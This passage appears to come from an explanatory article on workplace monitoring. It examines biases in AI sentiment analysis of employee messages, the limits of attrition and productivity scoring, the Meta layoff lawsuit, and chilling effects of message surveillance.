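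### Whose messages software misreads

Mistakes are more serious when they repeatedly affect the same people. Most sentiment tools learn from labels that readers assign to text, or from large amounts of other people's writing, so they can learn to treat one group's way of writing as normal and misjudge people who write differently.

In African American English, as in many other dialects, a sentence can repeat a negative without canceling it, so "I ain't got no problem with it" means the writer has no problem. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* found that people used more negations when they were angry or sad. A simple tool that relied on this pattern could count two negatives and the word "problem" and rate a contented employee as angry or sad. A capable language model should understand the sentence, but it could still judge the writer's tone more harshly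 than it would if the sentence were in standard English.

People writing in a second language may sound curt without meaning to. "Send me the file today" may be a direct translation of an ordinary request, from someone who has not learned to add "when you get a chance". If native speakers find such messages curt, a tool trained on their labels can classify them that way too.

Disabled employees may also mention illness more often for practical reasons. In Koch and colleagues' study, health words such as "sick" and "medication" predicted lower arousal. That pattern can hold across a large sample and still be wrong for someone who takes medication every day and feels fine. "Moving our call, infusion ran late" is a scheduling message, but a tool that treats medical words as a sign of low mood would penalize the employee for having a treatment schedule.

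Li and colleagues' results support the general concern by showing that a reader's background can affect the labels. Human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race matched the writer's own labels slightly but significantly better than readers who did not. Each group had too few participants to show which trait mattered. The study did not test dialect, second-language writing or disability, so it gives no error rates for those groups.

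Li and colleagues found that telling the models the writer's age, gender and race helped very little, with the median F1 staying at about 0.40. They also cite a 2023 study in which similar instructions did not reduce gender and racial bias in models' labels. An employer that gave a mood tool its employees' race would also create a new problem.

Newer models probably misread fewer unfamiliar sentences, but overall accuracy can improve without closing the gap between groups. If a tool's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% for most staff and from 70% to 80% for second-language writers, the gap is still ten points. Buyers should ask for each group's error rate, preferably measured against what the writers said they felt.

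### Does averaging fix the errors?

An employer might accept all of this but say it only wants departmental averages. If the software overrates some people and underrates others at random, the mistakes should largely cancel. This is a good argument for random errors. If a typical individual error is *s* points, the typical error in an average of *n* people is *s*/√*n*. A tool that is usually off by 20 points on a 100-point scale would be off by about 1 point for a department of 400.

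The argument fails for errors that run in the same direction. Suppose that two departments of 400 people have the same true mood, 60 out of 100, and that the tool scores second-language writers 10 points too low. They make up 10% of the legal department and 60% of logistics. Apart from random error, the dashboard shows:

- Legal: 60 − (0.10 × 10) = 59
- Logistics: 60 − (0.60 × 10) = 54

Logistics appears 5 points unhappier because of who works there. With 10,000 people in each department, the false gap would still be 5 points, but the random error in each average would shrink to 0.2 points, making the employer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

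Mood charts are most credible when employers compare each department only with itself. If the logistics department's score falls from 54 to 48 while its staff and the tool stay the same, any constant bias cancels out, and something has probably changed.

Even then, the bias has to stay constant. If the share of second-language writers in logistics rises from 60% to 80%, its score falls by 2 points though nobody's mood has changed. An update to the vendor's model can shift every score overnight. During a week of server problems, engineers can mention crashes and failures so often that all their scores fall, even while the team is pleased with how well it is coping.

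An average also leaves out people who write nothing. The students in Sun and colleagues' study talked less when they felt worse, and if employees' messages follow the same pattern, the unhappiest people will contribute the least. This could matter a great deal in small teams. Obaidi and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation using data from 45 developers and found that leaving one person out of a mood survey could significantly distort the result for an average-sized team.

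Even when a chart shows a real drop in sentiment, someone still has to find the cause. In *Employee listening* (2026), Green interviewed several specialists about this for Human Resources Director. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner said that sentiment analysis can flag a drop in a team's tone but cannot show whether workload, a manager or a reorganization caused it. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, made a similar point about patterns in Slack, and argued that surveys are useful because employees answering them interpret their own experience. Anna Tavis of New York University, who was more optimistic about workplace data, considers surveys noisy and inaccurate and expects data from communication tools to replace much of what they do now.

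Burton's point holds for a score, but a language model can also summarize the reasons employees give. If fifty people in logistics complain about the new shift schedule, the summary will mention the schedule. The schedule may be why they are unhappy, or it may be the complaint they feel safe putting in writing while they keep quiet about their manager. The employer would have to ask them to find out. An anonymous survey repeated over several months would also show whether the mood chart rises and falls with how employees say they feel.

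## Predicting who will leave

An employer may care more about whether Dana will resign than about how she feels. Resignations are also easier to study than feelings, because each has a date that a vendor can check its forecasts against.

An attrition risk score estimates how likely an employee is to leave within a stated period. A manager who sees a score of 20% needs to know what kinds of departure it covers, because a tool trained on everyone who left may flag people the company was about to dismiss or people close to retirement. The period matters too, since a 20% chance of leaving this year is a much smaller risk than a 20% chance of leaving this month. Whether the score is high also depends on the company's usual turnover. An annual risk of 20% is twice the average at a company that loses 10% of its staff a year, but half the average at a call center that loses 40%.

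Many of these scores don't use messages. *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks*, from SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, describes a kind of tool that compares everyone who left in the past 12 months with everyone who stayed. FM Magazine's *Using predictive analytics in employee retention* lists pay, promotions, performance reviews and length of commute among the usual inputs. Wolf, an executive at the bank Credit Suisse, told SHRM that ten facts about an employee were enough to estimate the probability that they would leave that year. An employer that wants to read messages for this purpose should be able to show that they improve on predictions made from personnel records alone.

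### Forecasting a resignation or finding a job search

Suppose the tool gives Dana a high risk score for leaving because her pay has not risen in three years and two teammates have left. The score is a forecast, and she may not have thought about leaving. If she writes to a friend, "Second interview is Thursday, cover for me?", software that flags the message has detected a job search already under way. A current language model should be good at finding such messages, but that doesn't make it good at forecasting.

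Employers can wrongly predict that someone will leave because they find signs of a job search. Recruiters visit job sites every day for work, and other employees look at advertisements to check whether they are underpaid. Some people interview elsewhere and decide to stay.

The best-known product of this kind, a system for monitoring employees' intentions to leave, became public in China in February 2022, when a picture of it circulated online. Reports said that Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had used it to track staff visits to job sites and how many résumés they sent. Zhihu said it had never installed or used the system, according to Pandaily's *Zhihu Denies Using Behavior Perception System to Monitor Employees* (2022).

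The product was the "behavioral perception system" made by Sangfor, a Chinese network security company. The China Project's *Chinese tech workers outraged by surveillance tool that flags employees* describes marketing materials that the magazine Caijing obtained. Sangfor's customers were mainly schools worried about internet addiction and companies that wanted to prevent leaks, find productivity problems or analyze who might resign. A Sangfor salesperson would not say whether Zhihu was a client, but said that most Chinese internet companies used its services "at varying degrees". The salesperson's statement is weak evidence that those companies tracked possible resignations, because a company could have bought Sangfor's products only to stop leaks.

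Other companies also sold this kind of software. Nikkei Asia's *China's tech workers pushed to limits by surveillance software* describes Third Eye, a program installed on every laptop at a Shanghai gaming company. It recorded chats and browsing and automatically flagged visits to job sites. China Daily's *Monitoring people in office could kill their will to work* (2022) recounts a social media post by someone who said his employer had laid him off after discovering that he had sent out his résumé during office hours. The post is one person's account, but it shows why employees were angry, since people who are only looking for another job still need their current one.

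### What managers' email revealed

Gloor, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues (2017) conducted the most detailed public study of resignations and company email, *Forecasting Managerial Turnover through E-Mail Based Social Network Analysis*. They analyzed 18 months of email from 866 managers at a global services company, 111 of whom quit. To protect confidentiality, the only email content they used was the subject lines.

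The researchers used the metadata to calculate how many people each manager emailed, how long replies took and how many messages ("nudges") it took to get a reply. They also calculated closeness centrality, which is high when a manager can reach everyone else in the email network through few intermediaries. Software then scored the subject lines for emotionality (how much the sentiment varied) and complexity (how rare the words were).

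Closeness best separated the managers who quit from those who stayed. Its correlation with leaving was −0.48, so managers who quit tended to be further from everyone else in the communication network. They also sent and received fewer nudges, but their reply times did not differ significantly.

To combine the measures, the researchers fitted logistic regressions, which estimate each manager's probability of leaving. They judged the fit by McFadden's adjusted R², which is around 0 when a model does no better than giving everyone the same probability:

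- Emotionality and complexity alone: 0.006
- Closeness alone: 0.283
- Closeness, nudges, tenure and time since promotion: 0.323
- All of these plus rank and emotionality: 0.323

At this company, the metadata contained almost all the useful information. Emotionality did not improve the fit, and the researchers left complexity out of the combined models after finding that it was not significant in the language-only model. But subject lines are a poor test of content. In the Enron collection, Gloor and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between the sentiment of subject lines and that of the messages themselves. The paper also describes leavers' language as more emotional, although it reports a negative correlation between emotionality and leaving.

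Some of the difference in closeness could also arise because managers who quit partway through the 18-month study had less time to email people. The researchers measured the fit on the same 866 managers they had used to build the models, so the figures do not show how well the method would predict anyone else's departure.

Because managers had to give three months' notice, Gloor and colleagues also compared leavers' email from four and five months before departure with their earlier email. In those two months, leavers contacted more people, moved closer to the center of the network and had to send more nudges to get an answer. This makes a warning system hard to design, because leavers were less central than those who stayed over the whole study but became more central just before they resigned. The comparison covered only leavers, so it does not show how many of the managers who stayed went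 through similar changes.

According to the NZ Herald, the industry analyst Josh Bersin said some firms had found that people were less engaged in their email for up to six months before quitting. *Promotion and resignation in employee networks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) studied the internal social platform of a Beijing company with 104 employees and found that the 25 who resigned tended to be on the edges of its networks. But Iorio, in *The Perils of Over Connection*, warns that top performers at the center of a network face overload and burnout, and calls turnover "very hard to predict". A model trained at a company where isolated people tend to leave could therefore miss overworked people at the center of another company's network.

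### A test on managers the model had not seen

*A Social Network Analysis Approach to People Analytics* (Zylka, 2024) includes a 2019 study, conducted with de Oliveira, Gloor and Joshi, that tested forecasts on people who weren't in the training data. The researchers had about 13 months of email from 3,952 managers at a global professional services firm, and 78 of those managers left. They trained a recurrent neural network, a model that processes data in time order, on three months of figures at a time. Most of the figures came from metadata, but a few described sentiment and word use. The researchers excluded each leaver's last three months so that the model wouldn't simply detect people who had already given notice.

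The test group included only 19 leavers, so the researchers combined their records to create thousands of artificial ones, until leavers made up half of the test cases. The model classified 80% of these cases correctly.

The paper reports a precision (the share of flagged managers who left) of 74.5% and a recall (the share of leavers who were flagged) of 84.4%. These figures seem to be swapped, because the test used equal numbers of leavers and stayers, and the reported accuracy is possible only if they are reversed. If so, the model flagged about 75% of leavers and about 15% of stayers. About 2% of the company's managers left, so at those rates only about 9% of the managers flagged across the company would be leavers.

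### What the words add

*Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) examines whether employees come to write like their colleagues, and what happens to those who don't. The study used the full text of 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees of an American technology company exchanged over five years.

They used the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count dictionaries to sort words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. For each employee and month, they calculated what share of the categorized words fell into each category, once for the messages the employee sent (*O*) and once for those the employee received (*I*). If *M* is the average of the two sets of shares, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

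JS(*O*, *I*) = ½ Σ *O* log₂(*O*/*M*) + ½ Σ *I* log₂(*I*/*M*)

The sums run over the 64 categories. The result is 0 when the two sets match and 1 when they have nothing in common. The researchers defined cultural fit as −log JS, so a smaller distance gives a higher fit.

A simplified example has only two categories, swear words and everything else. If 10% of the words Dana receives are swear words and she never swears, the distance is about 0.052. If she starts to swear half as often as her colleagues, the distance falls to about 0.007 and her fit rises. Employees at this company aligned more on swearing than on any other category.

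Fit predicted dismissal better than resignation. Employees with very low fit had a 46% chance of being made to leave within three years, four times the chance for employees with median fit. Newcomers who started closer to their colleagues' style, or moved toward it faster in their first six months, were also less likely to be made to leave. Neither measure significantly predicted who would quit. The estimates for quitting were in the same direction, though, and the analysis included only 56 resignations, so it could have missed a real effect.

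The fit of people who later quit rose at first, just as it did for colleagues who had joined in the same month and stayed. But the leavers' fit peaked about halfway through their time at the company and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a weakening attachment.

An employer could not use this to predict resignations without more work. The researchers located the peak as a fraction of each leaver's total time at the company, which nobody knows until the person has left. They compared group averages and did not test whether a falling score could identify individuals about to resign. They also chose word categories that capture style and largely ignore topic, so their measure would probably miss most of the meaning of a message about a second job interview.

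Neither this study nor the one by Gloor and colleagues shows how many more resignations an employer could predict from the full text of messages than from metadata and the personnel file combined. An employer would want to know this before reading everyone's messages.

### Language models and an invented company

No published study seems to have tested whether a current language model can use real workplace messages to predict who will resign. *Multi-View Graph Convolution Network for Internal Talent Recommendation Based on Enterprise Emails* (2025) uses company email, but to match employees with internal jobs.

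In the closest recent work, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a short description of an employee, without any of her messages. She was a married woman in her thirties with a degree, a low-paid entry-level sales job and at most two years at the company. Both models predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation focused mainly on her short tenure, while Sonnet 4.5's focused on the low pay and junior job for someone of her age and education. The researchers were studying whether models' explanations help people predict the models' behavior, so this example is not evidence that either model can forecast resignations.

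The details in that description match a dataset that IBM released for practice and that many papers on attrition use. IBM's data scientists invented its 1,470 employees, 237 of whom leave. If overtime predicts leaving in this dataset, that is because of how IBM generated the records. A program that scores well has learned the patterns IBM built into the data, which may or may not resemble the reasons people quit a hospital or a bank. The dataset also contains no messages, and because it is a single snapshot, researchers cannot use it to train a model on one year and test it on the next.

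That kind of test matters because the reasons people leave can change. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025) tracked 121,883 finance professionals in Hong Kong and found that a person's probability of leaving rose by 23% once 30% of their peers had left. Features of the firm and of people's networks predicted departures better than individual traits did. But departures became harder to predict over time, and a company that bought a model because of its past results might not notice that it had become less accurate.

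### How many flags are right

Suppose that 1,000 of a company's 10,000 employees leave in a year, and that a tool flags 70% of those who leave and 15% of those who stay. These rates are close to those in the 2019 study. The tool would flag 700 people who leave and 1,350 who stay, so 34% of its flags would be correct.

If the employer wants to predict who will leave in the next six months, and only 5% will, a tool with the same error rates correctly flags 350 of the 500 leavers and wrongly flags 1,425 of the 9,500 others. Its precision falls to 20%. The last row of the table uses the 2% leaving rate from the 2019 study.

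| Leavers among 10,000 staff | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one year) | 700 | 1,350 | 34% |
| 500 (six months) | 350 | 1,425 | 20% |
| 200 (2% leaving rate) | 140 | 1,470 | 9% |

The tool is still much better than chance. Picking names at random would give a precision of 10% for the year and 5% for the six months. Some of the 1,425 people wrongly flagged in the six-month window will leave shortly after it ends.

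Whether 20% precision is good enough depends on how the employer uses the predictions. If managers only ask flagged employees how things are going, four out of five of those conversations are unnecessary but probably harmless. Managers who stop giving flagged employees long projects, however, penalize four people who were staying for every one who was leaving.

### IBM's 95 percent

In 2019 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, told CNBC that the company could predict with 95 percent accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. IBM did not reveal the algorithms, according to *Is Artificial Intelligence Replacing HR Soon?* from Fisher College of Business.

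According to the NZ Herald, IBM's predictions of who would leave did not draw on employees' email, external social media accounts or internal message boards. The tool considered thousands of factors, such as tenure, recent promotions and how an employee's pay compared with that of others. However, *Innovative HR Analytics to Drive Business Results with Higher Impact*, a presentation by an IBM human resources director, listed "early identification of employee attrition based on social media engagement" among the results of a separate project (Vanstraelen, 2016).

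The figure itself could mean several things. Take the six-month example again, with 500 leavers among 10,000 staff:

- If 95% is the share of all predictions that are right, a program that says nobody will leave achieves it. So does one that flags 500 people and is wrong about half of them, since it makes 250 false flags and misses 250 leavers.
- If it is the share of leavers the tool catches, the tool finds 475 of the 500, but it could also be flagging thousands of people who stay.
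- If it is precision, 95% of the people flagged really leave. This would be an astonishing result, and it would also mean that IBM's efforts to keep them hardly ever worked.

"Accuracy" normally means the share of all predictions that are correct, which can be high even if a model identifies nobody who leaves. Yuan and colleagues pointed out this problem in their own data, where predicting that nobody resigns is right 76% of the time. *Mitigating Attrition* (2025) recommends precision and recall for this reason. IBM's accuracy figure alone is not enough to judge whether its tool is excellent or useless.

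Diane Gherson, IBM's head of human resources, also said that the program left out low performers. Brian Kropp of Gartner, which had IBM as a client, said that it was still somewhat unclear how well such systems worked, but that they were better than a manager's guess. Even a sound figure from 2019 might not have stayed accurate, because the pandemic changed why people stay or leave, as *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Lewis, 2021) points out.

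### When the employer acts on the score

Rometty said the tool prompted managers to "do something now so it never enters their mind". Such interventions make the tool's accuracy much harder to measure. Gherson gave the example of a software engineer whom the system had flagged. The engineer knew that three women from her university program had been promoted faster than she had, but her manager didn't know she was comparing herself with them. IBM gave her mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed. Her personnel record would look the same whether these measures kept her or she had never intended to leave.

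In the one-year example, suppose that managers act on all 2,050 flags and persuade 300 of the 700 future leavers to stay. Only 400 flagged employees now leave, so the tool's measured precision drops from 34% to about 20%, even though its forecasts were as good as before. If the vendor retrains the model on that year's records, it may learn that people like those 300 are likely to stay. It would then stop flagging them, and managers would no longer try to persuade them to stay.

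A flag can also cause the resignation it predicts. Suppose managers quietly pass over flagged employees for promotion because they expect them to leave soon, and 135 of the 1,350 wrongly flagged people quit as a result. Then 835 of the 2,050 flagged employees leave, and measured precision rises to 41%, so the harm makes the tool look more accurate. Employees would struggle to prove this, since they rarely know that a score exists. California lawmakers considered a ban on behavioral prediction at work but dropped it.

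An employer can measure how well the scores predict departures by calculating them, hiding them from every manager for six months and then checking who left. To learn whether intervening helps, it could then show managers the flags for a random half of the flagged employees and compare how many people leave from each half. Without this comparison, an employer can't tell how many of the people it kept would have stayed anyway. Vanstraelen's slides attribute $271 million in net benefits to pay raises for likely leavers, but they show no such comparison.

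## Scoring productivity from messages

If Dana stays, her employer may want to know how much work she does. A productivity score is a number meant to stand for an employee's output, built partly or wholly from digital activity. But activity is not output, and the employer's real interest is in what the output is worth:

- Activity is what Dana does all day, such as sending 60 messages about unpaid invoices.
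- Output is what she produces, such as 12 corrected invoices.
- Value is what the output is worth to the company, such as $40,000 in payments it would otherwise have lost.

Messages are a good record of activity when the work happens in email or chat. They show output when the message is itself the product, like a support agent's answer to a customer, or when someone reports a result ("All 12 are fixed"). A language model can find such reports, which a message count cannot, but it may give more credit to people who announce their work than to those who don't. Value rarely appears in messages. The $40,000 is recorded in the accounting system, and even that doesn't show whether those customers would have paid without Dana.

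### An engineer and a manager

Suppose Priya, an engineer, sends six messages and completes three tasks a week, while each of her four teammates completes six tasks. She ranks last on both measures. But one of her messages, "You're locking the tables in the wrong order," helps a colleague who has been stuck for two days.

Without her help, though, the teammates would finish only four tasks each. If she left, the team would complete 16 tasks a week instead of 27, so she accounts for 11, nearly twice as many as a teammate who finishes six and helps nobody.

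A language model that read whole message threads might detect that problems tend to end soon after one employee, Priya, writes. It would miss the help she gives in person. It also could not measure how much her teammates would have finished without her, because that never happened. Her employer would probably learn more by checking how the team's output changes when she goes on vacation.

Marcus manages a sales team. Nearly all his work is conversation, and his messages and meeting transcripts capture most of it. Although this makes him look like a much better candidate for this kind of scoring, a message count would reward him for giving confusing instructions. His team simply carries out a clear instruction, but a confusing one leads to thirty messages of clarification.

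A language model could tell the two threads apart and list the decisions Marcus made, which is a real improvement on counting. It still would not show whether he was right to drop a product. That might take a year to become clear from sales.

### What Slack messages reveal about knowledge

A more modest use of messages is to find out who knows what. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) tested this on 27,188 Slack messages from 43 users in 94 channels at one company, covering seven and a half years.

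The researchers gave the messages to seven language models and instructed each one to list the technologies, methods and concepts in a person's messages and mark each as known (2), maybe known (1) or unknown (0), with a reason. They averaged the results across channels. Then 27 of the users (18 employed, nine students) rated their own knowledge of the listed terms from 0 to 100 without seeing the models' estimates.

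The main result is the mean absolute error, the average gap between a person's self-rating *y* and the model's estimate *ŷ*, whichever is higher:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*y* − *ŷ*|

| Model | Mean absolute error (points) | Median absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.13 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.68 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.74 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.95 | 25.0 |
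| GPT-5 | 32.70 | 28.5 |
| o3 | 32.71 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.38 | 30.0 |

An error of 21 points is large. If the self-ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100 in steps of five, someone who guessed 50 every time would be off by about 26 points on average, and only the two Gemini models would do better. This comparison is rough because the real ratings were probably not spread evenly. Watanabe and Ishimaru compare the models only with each other, but an employer would want to know how much better any of them does than guessing the same number every time.

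Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy improved only weakly with more messages. The participants had written between 3 and 10,819 messages each, with a median of 208. The model tended to make large errors about people who had written very little, but for the others its errors did not shrink steadily as the number of messages grew. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many Slack messages are acknowledgments, small talk or coordination, which contain little evidence of expertise.

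The self-ratings are an imperfect measure of skill. A woman who has built several databases may rate her database skills at only 60 because she knows how much she still gets wrong, and a man may give himself the same score after a short course. A model that rated her higher than him would be right, but the test would count the difference as an error. An exam, or ratings from colleagues who had worked with both, would be a better check.

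Participants also rated only terms that the software had already found in the messages, so the test could not show when a model missed a skill that someone never mentioned. The instruction further disadvantages quiet people because it defines "unknown" as insufficient evidence of knowledge. Priya could know more about databases than anyone else in the company and get a 0 because she mentioned them only once.

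All seven models are out of date, and current ones can probably extract more from the same archive. But they still can't detect knowledge that a person never expresses in the chat. Measuring knowledge also isn't the same as measuring output, since someone can understand databases thoroughly and finish very little work.

To validate a productivity score, an employer would need a measure of output that does not come from messages, such as cases resolved or contracts signed. The employer would also have to compare people in similar jobs and test the score on employees whose records were not used to build it. Dismissals are a poor substitute for a measure of output. Srivastava and colleagues found that employees who wrote differently from their coworkers were more likely to be forced to leave, but managers may dismiss people for fitting in badly as well as for producing little.

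### Microsoft's Productivity Score

Microsoft released a feature called Productivity Score in late 2020. It scored an organization on how its staff used Microsoft's software, in categories such as communication, meetings and teamwork. Administrators could also look up employees by name and see, for example, on how many of the past 28 days each had sent an email or posted in a chat.

These figures were a fairly crude measure of activity. Someone who sent a one-word email every working day scored higher than someone who wrote fifty careful emails in three days and spent the rest of the month on a design.

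Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher in Vienna, criticized the feature that November as a tool for workplace surveillance, and his criticism spread quickly. On December 1, Microsoft announced that it would remove individual names and report the communication measures only for the organization as a whole. It also said it would make clear that the score measured an organization's adoption of technology and not individual behavior. It later renamed the feature Adoption Score.

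However, the change applied to only one product. In June 2022, *WFH*, by the campaign group Privacy International, described another Microsoft dashboard, the Teams Admin Center, where an administrator could still select a particular person and see how long they had spent on calls, how many messages they had exchanged, and how many group and one-to-one meetings they had attended. An employer could therefore still use the data to rank its staff by chat activity, though less conveniently.

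### When people work for the score

A measure can track output reasonably well until an employer rewards people for scoring well on it. Busy employees may send more messages, so message counts may help show who is busy. Once a bonus depends on the count, employees have a reason to send messages they otherwise would not, and the count becomes a less reliable sign of who is busy. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

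Suppose Dana sends three messages in an hour of ordinary work and twenty in an hour of posting filler such as "Thanks!" and "Following up on this". In a normal 40-hour week, she sends 120 messages. If she spends two of those hours on filler, she sends (38 × 3) + (2 × 20) = 154. Her score rises by 28%, while her real work falls by 5%. A colleague who spends all 40 hours on ordinary work now looks less productive than Dana, although he does more.

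This trick would fail if the language model ignored filler. Dana could then ask an AI assistant to write detailed progress updates, which would take her even less time than the filler did, and the employer's model would be scoring text written by another model.

Some employees fake activity. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment management business over simulated keyboard activity that gave the impression of active work. The dismissals show that some employees thought appearing active was worth the risk, but they don't show how common this was, because the bank could only dismiss the people it caught.

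Measuring output instead of activity does not remove the problem. In 2016 the authorities fined the same bank $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorized. New accounts are an output that normally has some value to a bank, but these had very little, and the scandal cost far more than they could have earned.

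### The Meta lawsuit

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees selected for layoffs sued under pseudonyms in federal court in California on July 13. The case appears to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026).

The plaintiffs allege that Meta "did not assemble the termination list through the considered judgment of managers", in a passage quoted by Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). They say it scored and ranked people with several internal systems, which Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists:

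- Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications and documents
- productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email
- dashboards showing how many AI tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) employees used
- AI-assisted performance reviews

According to FindLaw, the plaintiffs say the "second brain" agents used an employee's communications and documents to replicate that person's output. Even if an agent did this well, that would be weak evidence about the employee's value. An agent trained on Priya's six messages a week would probably replicate her work poorly, while one trained on many status updates might closely match the output of an employee who contributes little.

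The central claim concerns employees who were disabled or had taken medical, parental or family leave. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint alleges that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave, and that Meta did not account for the leave. One plaintiff says her AI-adoption score fell because the system treated her time away as a gap, according to the law firm Holland & Hart.

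A score could penalize employees for taking leave without anyone intending it. Suppose two employees each earn 40 points in every week they work, and the employer adds up the points over 26 weeks. The one who works throughout gets 1,040 points, while the one who takes ten weeks of leave gets 640, or 38% less, for work at the same rate. Dividing by weeks worked gives both of them 40. Even the corrected score could be unfair in the weeks after the second employee returns, when colleagues have taken over her projects and she has fewer conversations to join.

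Meta denies the allegations. Linh Doan, a Meta human resources director, said in a sworn declaration that business leaders made the selections using documented, neutral criteria. Sellers lists the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Doan also said that AI made none of the decisions and that Meta did not choose any plaintiff because of leave or disability.

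The two accounts contradict each other about who made the decisions, but under either one, scores could have affected the decisions indirectly. Meta's list includes past performance ratings, and the plaintiffs say, according to Carrier Management, that performance reviews depended partly on how much employees had adopted AI. If so, a leader could have chosen people by their ratings, without opening a productivity dashboard, and still have relied on a number that leave had lowered. Nobody has established that this happened, but the possibility means that human decision-making, which some laws require for dismissals, would not fully answer the claim.

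### What the judge decided

The plaintiffs asked Judge William Orrick for a temporary restraining order to stop Meta from completing their layoffs while they pursued their claims in private arbitration. He refused on July 17. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than showing that they would probably win. The sworn statements conflicted, and the plaintiffs had not yet been able to obtain Meta's records to test its account. They "were not in the rooms where it happened", Orrick wrote, and Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) treats this as the basic difficulty with such cases.

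Orrick also found that most of the harm was reparable. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists the five kinds of harm the plaintiffs claimed: losing health insurance, leave time, unvested shares, immigration status, and any chance to undo the layoffs once Meta had completed them. An arbitrator could compensate them for all of these except the loss of immigration status. Four plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored, and after losing their jobs they would have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick wrote that this harm was probably irreparable and might justify an injunction. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* reports that he gave Meta until July 23 to explain why it had selected those four.

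By the next hearing, on August 24, Orrick was more skeptical. The plaintiffs were now seeking a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would preserve their jobs and benefits. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick said they were unlikely to get one, because he did not think the record showed they would probably succeed, and that their claims seemed better suited to arbitration. The July order and the August hearing both concerned whether the plaintiffs would keep their jobs for the time being, and neither produced a finding on whether Meta used AI to choose them for layoffs or discriminated against them.

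The plaintiffs, like most American workers, had signed agreements to arbitrate disputes with their employer. They could go to court only because the agreements contain a narrow exception for orders that temporarily block an irreversible step, according to the Reuters analysis on Euronext's website. Arbitration is confidential and rules out a class action. The employment lawyer Christine Webber told Reuters that even someone who proved that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

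In arbitration the plaintiffs can still ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. All 26 say they were disabled or had taken leave, so they cannot show from their own cases alone whether Meta selected such people unusually often. An auditor could compare everyone Meta selected with similar employees it kept. If 12% of those selected had taken leave but only 6% of comparable staff had, Meta would need to explain the difference. The auditor could then recalculate any scores and ratings without the weeks of leave and see who would no longer have been selected.

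## Does being monitored make employees say less?

Suppose Dana hears about the Meta lawsuit and learns that her own employer analyzes Teams messages. At the next reorganization she types another joke but deletes it before sending. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or action because they expect someone to watch or punish them. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told CNBC that message monitoring "results in a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". Her claim is plausible but hard to test.

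### What counts as a chilling effect

If employees send fewer messages after an employer announces monitoring, there are several possible reasons:

- Deterrence: a salesman stops sending sexual remarks to a colleague, which is what the employer wanted.
- Displacement: Dana's team moves its complaints to a group chat on their own phones. The employer sees fewer complaints, but the team may be complaining as much as ever.
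- Tact: someone keeps quiet about a colleague's mistake to spare her embarrassment.
- Resignation: someone has stopped raising a problem because nobody ever fixes it.

Researchers who study silence at work usually ask people why they kept quiet. The questionnaire in *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* lists reasons for not raising a problem, such as "fear of negative consequences", not wanting to embarrass others, and believing that nothing would have changed. Only fear fits a chilling effect, and even then the person may fear a bad-tempered boss rather than monitoring. Some people also have nothing to say, so *Reading the Wind* separates employees who rarely make suggestions from those who have an opinion and consciously withhold it.

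Suppose the billing department writes 200 messages a month that criticize management, and the number falls to 120 after the company announces it will analyze Teams messages. In a similar office with no announcement, the number falls from 200 to 180 over the same period. The announcement then probably explains about 60 of billing's drop of 80. If 10 of those 60 messages would have been abusive and another 35 moved to personal phones, the chilling effect is the remaining 15 messages a month.

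A convincing study would have to show that employees said fewer lawful things in total because they expected to be monitored. An employer could run one by announcing the monitoring in a randomly chosen half of its offices, then using an anonymous survey to ask staff in every office what they had wanted to say at work but had not said anywhere.

### Recorded meetings

Direct evidence about workplace messages is scarce. The closest natural experiment comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Woolley and Gardner report in *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation* that in 1994 the committee began publishing word-for-word transcripts of its meetings after a delay, and announced that it would also release transcripts of earlier, secret meetings. Members now knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

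In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyze the discussions before and after the change, and found that members communicated very differently afterward. Economic theory predicts a discipline effect, in which people prepare better because others will judge them, and a conformity effect, in which they avoid standing out. Hansen and his co-authors found both, and their measure of members' influence suggested that the discipline effect was stronger.

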